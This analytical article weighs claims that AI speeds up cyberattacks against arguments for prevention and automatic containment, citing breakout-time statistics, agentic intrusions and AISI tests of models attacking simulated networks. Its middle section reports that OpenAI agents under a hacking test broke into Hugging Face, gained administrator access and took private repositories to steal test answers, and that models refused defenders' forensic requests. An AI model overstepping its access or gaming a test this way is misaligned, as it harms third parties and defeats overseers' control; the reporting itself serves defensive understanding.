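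More than one attacker may have used AI, even though only one case was verified in a year's work. Sophos says it is nearly impossible to prove that a model wrote a phishing email, and an AI-written script may look like any other. The low count is stronger evidence against autonomous AI attacks, which would probably leave more traces, than against attackers using AI to help with commands and scripts. ReliaQuest's release gives a much higher figure, with 80% of the ransomware groups it analysed using AI or automation. That figure would include groups that used conventional scripts without AI, and Hutchins's objection depends on the distinction between AI and automation.

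AI may well have sped up some of the intrusions included in CrowdStrike's 2025 average breakout time, but nothing published so far shows that AI caused most of the fall in that average.

### Agentic attacks in 2026

The evidence for 2026 is different because investigators have watched AI agents carry out intrusions. In September 2026, Meyers told theCUBE, a paid media partner of CrowdStrike's conference, that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 agentic adversaries in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). He said that one of them, Revenant Spider, had used an agent in an intrusion, and that agents were now part of ransomware operations.

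The figure of 26 is a count of groups, so it measures adoption rather than speed. CrowdStrike tracks more than 290 named adversaries, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so even if that total includes all 26, they are only about 9% of it. That is compatible with Hutchins's view, from the same month, that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. A group is counted even if it uses an agent only once, and most attacks could still come from people using ordinary tools.

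In Meyers's most detailed case, an agent working for a group called Vault Panda ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds, and he said his team watched it learn as it went. No person could type, read and decide at that rate for an hour. But the 58 minutes covered the entire intrusion, and Meyers did not say when the agent reached its second machine. At its average pace, it would have run 550 commands in 29 minutes, the average eCrime breakout time in 2025, so it beat that average only if it needed fewer than 550 commands to break out. Vault Panda is also linked to China, so the eCrime average does not include its intrusions.

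Sam Rubin, senior vice president of Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a comparable case to reporters in August 2026, according to IT Brew. He said an attacker's AI agents had exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in one organisation within ten hours, and that people would have needed a couple of weeks. That makes the agents more than 30 times faster in calendar time, but part of the gain comes from working without breaks. A human team working eight hours a day for ten days would have spent 80 hours, eight times as long as the agents. Rubin's figure for people is also an estimate from experience, since nobody had people attack the same organisation for comparison.

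Both cases are good evidence that agents do much more work in an hour than people do. They do not show that there is "no breakout time", as Kurtz put it, because neither Meyers nor Rubin said when the attacker first reached another system. That may well have happened sooner than it would have with a person in charge, but this is an inference from the overall pace.

SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike's 2026 threat-hunting report, which covers the year to June, is the first edition to count automated attacks as well as intrusions by a person at a keyboard. The report also found that AI agents now trigger detection leads at 2.5 times the human rate. A lead is only a reason to investigate, and some may come from harmless agents that a company runs itself. If CrowdStrike also starts including automated attacks in its average breakout time, the next figure could drop sharply even if human intruders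 are no faster than before.

### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has AI models attack simulated company networks without human help. Hutchins cites its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts. He puts the cost at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success and argues that a gang could easily hire several people for that.

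Before the test was published in April 2026, no publicly released model had completed an attack on that network, called The Last Ones. This lends some support to Hutchins's account of 2025. If the best models of that year could not finish an attack on a weak network, autonomous agents are unlikely to have determined how fast the average criminal moved. But a breakout needs only the early steps of an attack, and AI could still have helped people with those.

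The result is out of date as a guide to current models. A newer version of Mythos became the first model to clear both of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) earlier simulations, The Decoder reports. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* followed on 1 December 2026 with results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

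*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Hutchins's argument from cost therefore no longer holds for the best models, since $168 is about a fiftieth of his lowest estimate, which was for an easier network. The newer model's median time was also 64% shorter than its predecessor's on the same task. Unlike the breakout averages, this is a like-for-like comparison, although it compares two AI models and not AI with people.

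The times are far from zero. They cover a whole attack on a well-secured network, so they can't be compared directly with a 29-minute average for a single step, but they suggest that good security still delays an AI attacker for hours. Some coverage contrasted the five-hour run with the five months the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent building the network. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares building a test with passing it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones.

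Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team to notice the attack and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began much like an intruder with a foothold, though without any passwords. But the network had no real users or cloud systems to exploit, and AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. It plans to run the next version from two starting points, outside the network and with a foothold inside, which would separate the time a model needs to break in from the time it needs to spread.

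## Do faster attacks require defence run by AI?

Kurtz wants AI agents to handle most of the response to faster attacks. Hutchins thinks that simple automatic rules would handle much of it better, and that a well-built network would leave less to respond to.

### What Kurtz proposes

In *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC*, an essay CrowdStrike published after its 2025 Fal.Con conference, Kurtz compared the future security operations centre (SOC) to a fleet of driverless cars, in which one remote operator replaces many drivers. He wrote that an analyst now works on one threat at a time but would in future manage many AI agents that sort alerts, analyse malicious software and write reports. People would set the agents' purpose and limits, and would stay in command because, he wrote, machines have no accountability and "don't feel consequences".

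SafeMind, which CrowdStrike (2026) launched a year later, also uses AI before an attack. It combines an offensive model (Red Tempest), a defensive model (Blue Solano) and harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. NVIDIA (2026), the chipmaker whose open models CrowdStrike built on, describes a test on a digital replica of its own network. Offensive agents look for a way through the replica and attack it. A defensive agent watches them, writes rules to detect the attack, checks the rules and deploys them, and then the cycle repeats.

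The first SafeMind product on sale is a service that uses Red Tempest to look for vulnerabilities in customers' software, according to CrowdStrike's *AI Security and Safety*. This work doesn't have to be done faster than an intruder can move. An agent can spend hours attacking a replica, where its mistakes don't cut off a real server.

CrowdStrike emphasised human expertise more in 2021. Under the heading "There Is No Auto-pilot in Cybersecurity", it wrote that its human experts had identified more than 65,000 potential intrusions in a year, or one every eight minutes. It said machines alone were not good at putting alerts in context or using hypotheses to hunt for intruders. Software already blocked malicious files automatically, so the main change is that Kurtz now wants AI to investigate as well. The company may have been right both times, because AI models have improved greatly since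 2021, but that depends on how well the new agents perform.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Kurtz's main example of what defenders face is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents did not enter Hugging Face's own systems until 11 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence of its connection to the intrusion, which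 it announced the next day.

The agents gained administrator access to internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared related to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with public models, closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

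Kurtz said in his September keynote that Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense," according to CRN. He is right that the agents could have done much more damage. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that they had administrator access to several groups of servers by 22:43 UTC on 11 July, almost 40 hours before their last recorded action. A criminal could have destroyed or ransomed much in that time, but OpenAI says its models were "hyperfocused" on the test. Still, the defence did end the intrusion. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it, and noze says the last action came after the security team cut network access.

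Kurtz also said that security tools detected the attack but didn't raise enough alarm to get anyone paged. The published accounts support him. According to noze, several tools produced signals, but the system didn't rate them serious enough. The agents spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Paging someone doesn't require AI, but working out which signals belong together may. Hugging Face says a language model that sorts its security data helped uncover the attack.

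His third complaint was that AI models refused to help with the forensics. Hugging Face confirms that commercial models blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. The refusals delayed the analysis of the attack, not its detection. GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model, so the case shows that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse such requests, but not that they need one built for security.

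Kurtz concluded that the attackers had frontier AI and the defenders didn't. Hugging Face couldn't use the leading commercial models when it needed them, but a better model would not have helped much if nobody acted on its warnings. OpenAI had that problem too. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to the same kind of test, and those on call advised there was no need to stop it.

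The timing also fits poorly with Kurtz's statement that there is "no time at all" to deal with such attacks. The agents took 4 hours 53 minutes to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to full control of a server, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Their breakout time may have been shorter, because they may have reached another system before then. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the incident, so Kurtz may know of faster steps. But on the published times, a person paged at the start could have intervened.

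### Where the minutes go

Suppose an alert goes off the moment an intruder gets in. An analyst takes 10 minutes to decide that the attack is real, and colleagues take another 30 to isolate the machine and lock the account. The total of 40 minutes is longer than the average eCrime breakout time in 2025, which was 29 minutes. If AI cuts the analyst's 10 minutes to one second, the response still takes 30 minutes, which is too slow to stop an average breakout.

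The table compares some hypothetical responses, including two in which software isolates the machine within five seconds of the decision.

| Response | Decision | Containment | Total | Beats 29 min? | Beats 27 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 10 min | 30 min | 40 min | No | No |
| AI decides, people contain | 1 s | 30 min | 30 min 1 s | No | No |
| People decide, software contains | 10 min | 5 s | 10 min 5 s | Yes | No |
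| Software does both | 1 s | 5 s | 6 s | Yes | Yes |

In this example, faster containment helps more than faster analysis. Hutchins makes the same point on MalwareTech. He says that in many organisations the SOC can't order containment itself, so other departments have to discuss it first, and that many AI products for the SOC don't shorten this delay. The ten-minute response in the third row would be fast enough against the average intruder, but not against the many who are faster than average.

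Only prevention or an action authorised in advance can work against a 27-second breakout. A fixed rule could trigger the action, or an AI agent could look at the alert, check what the user has been doing and decide whether to act. Both run at machine speed. The rule is faster and more predictable, but the agent can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

An agent may even be too slow for the fastest cases. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to process a text as long as his article. His estimate is probably too high, because he seems to use the speed at which models write, and they read much faster. But an agent that has to run several searches before it decides could easily take more than 27 seconds. One way around this may be for the agent to write detection rules in advance, as SafeMind's defensive agent does, so that the rules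 can act immediately.

With either method, people can decide beforehand what the software may do, and they can review and reverse its actions later, but they can't approve each one. VentureBeat concluded in spring 2026 that neither CrowdStrike nor its competitor Cisco had reconciled human oversight with a 27-second response.

### Hutchins's alternative

Hutchins would rather make speed less important. He recommends Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a protected area, so that an intruder who controls the machine still can't read them. Another Windows feature, LAPS, gives each computer its own administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't open all the others. Network segmentation restricts which machines can connect to each other, and most staff computers don't need to connect directly. He adds that administrators should never use their most powerful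 accounts to log in to staff computers. If the technician who fixed the clerk's printer had followed a similar rule, the laptop would have held no useful password.

These measures work equally well against a person, a script and an AI agent. For intruders who get past them, Hutchins wants automatic containment. When security software raises an alert for password theft, he says, it should immediately cut the machine off from the network and the internet and lock the affected accounts. Ordinary work rarely triggers such an alert, and he argues that a company can reconnect a laptop later but "can't un-ransom a network". Nearly all endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch computers for signs of intrusion, can respond this way without generative AI.

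Some people who promote AI for defence agree with much of this. In its technical report, OpenAI calls for more defensive AI but also says that limited permissions, segmentation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". Underhill reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Fal.Con that powerful models need fixed security controls around them. CrowdStrike's Zaitsev told VentureBeat that security teams had "known what to do for five, ten, fifteen years". The Hugging Face case also supports this view, since noze blames ordinary configuration mistakes for turning a limited compromise into a serious one.

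### What fixed rules miss

Prevention cannot stop every attack. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and many of the intruders in ReliaQuest's incidents started with high privileges. Protecting the passwords on a laptop does little against an intruder who already has an administrator's password.

Many signs of an attack are also ambiguous. A 3 a.m. login to an administrator's account may come from an intruder or from the administrator fixing a fault. Zaitsev told VentureBeat that in most logs, an AI agent using an employee's browser looks identical to the employee. Software can tell them apart by tracing which program opened the browser, but that doesn't show whether the agent is doing its job or carrying out an attack. If a rule isolated every such machine, it would cut off everyone who uses an AI assistant, but ignoring them all would miss the attacks.

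People can make these judgements, but only for a limited number of alerts. CrowdStrike handles more than 100,000 alerts a week, according to Underhill. If each took ten minutes, they would take about 16,700 hours, or the full working week of more than 400 analysts. Companies can reduce the number by switching off useless alerts, as Hutchins suggests, but some of the rest will still need judgement. The need for judgement at this volume is a much better argument for AI agents than the 27-second record, because it shows why a faster fixed rule would not be enough.

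Hutchins accepts that generative AI should help human analysts sort alerts faster. He doubts that agents can replace the analysts, because defence is harder to automate than attack. An attacking agent can usually detect whether a step has worked, whereas a defending agent has to work out where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether containment has succeeded, without disrupting the business.

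Elastic, a competitor of CrowdStrike, says its ordinary detection rules already cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. That may be true, but Hugging Face's tools also produced signals, and a rule helps only if someone has judged its alerts reliable enough to act on.

### The cost of a false alarm

Whether to isolate a machine automatically depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *C* the cost of isolating a machine by mistake, and *L* the loss that isolation would prevent in a real attack. The expected cost of isolating is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. Isolating therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

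Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful attack would cost $1 million. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, isolation is worthwhile even if only about one alert in 2,000 is real. If wrongly isolating a vital server costs $200,000, isolation is worthwhile only if the alert has at least about a 17% chance of being real. Hutchins's advice to "shoot first, ask questions later" is therefore clearly right for the laptop, but whether it is right for the server depends on how reliable the alert is.

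The threshold rises if isolation comes too late to prevent some of the damage. If isolation would save only $500,000, the server's threshold is about 29%. Attackers could also exploit automatic isolation by setting off false alarms to shut down a company's servers.

An AI agent could help most with alerts that are too doubtful for immediate action but too dangerous to leave in a queue. If 50 of 1,000 alerts about vital servers are real attacks, the 5% chance that an alert is real is below the 17% threshold, so isolating a server after every alert would do more harm than good. An agent might check each alert within seconds and flag 45 of the 50 attacks. If it also flags 38 of the 950 harmless alerts, 54% of its flags are real and isolation is worthwhile. If it flags 285 harmless ones, only 14% are real and isolation isn't worthwhile, even though the agent is just as fast and catches just as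 many attacks.

### Speed and errors in practice

CrowdStrike's published figures for SafeMind do not include that false-alarm rate. In its release, the company reports a 29% higher detection rate, six times faster remediation and 99% lower costs than unnamed "leading frontier models and open-source baselines". If the comparison model caught 60% of attacks, a 29% improvement could mean 77% or 89%, depending on whether CrowdStrike means per cent or percentage points. Six times faster remediation could mean ten minutes instead of an hour, which is shorter than the average breakout time, or one hour instead of six, which is longer.

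NVIDIA attributes the accuracy and cost results to CrowdStrike's internal evaluations. CrowdStrike may well have the missing numbers, because its *Benchmaxxing* says the company measures cost, delay and the full distribution of errors when it tests AI systems.

There is better evidence for Falcon, the company's established security platform. Falcon passed AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Test 2025* (2025), which required products to detect at least two-thirds of the attack steps and raise no more than two alerts in scenarios designed to test for noise. In December 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) reported 100% detection and no false positives in an evaluation by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. These tests measured false alarms, but they predate SafeMind and did not test whether AI agents can run a SOC. A perfect score in a limited test also does not rule out errors in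 daily use. For instance, a product that raises no false alarms in 100 harmless situations could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

CrowdStrike's managed service, in which its own staff and agents defend customers, comes closer to a real-world trial. Austin Murphy, who runs it, said that the company samples its agents' decisions and checks whether a principal-level analyst would have made the same ones. Underhill, who reported his remarks, does not say how often they match. If agents handled all 100,000 weekly alerts and matched the experts 99% of the time, they would still disagree on 1,000 a week. The harm would depend on whether those were missed attacks, wrongful isolations or harmless differences.

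A convincing trial would give the same alerts to analysts working alone, analysts using AI, AI agents working alone and a good set of fixed rules. It would measure how long each took to contain the real attacks, how many attacks each missed and how many machines each isolated by mistake.
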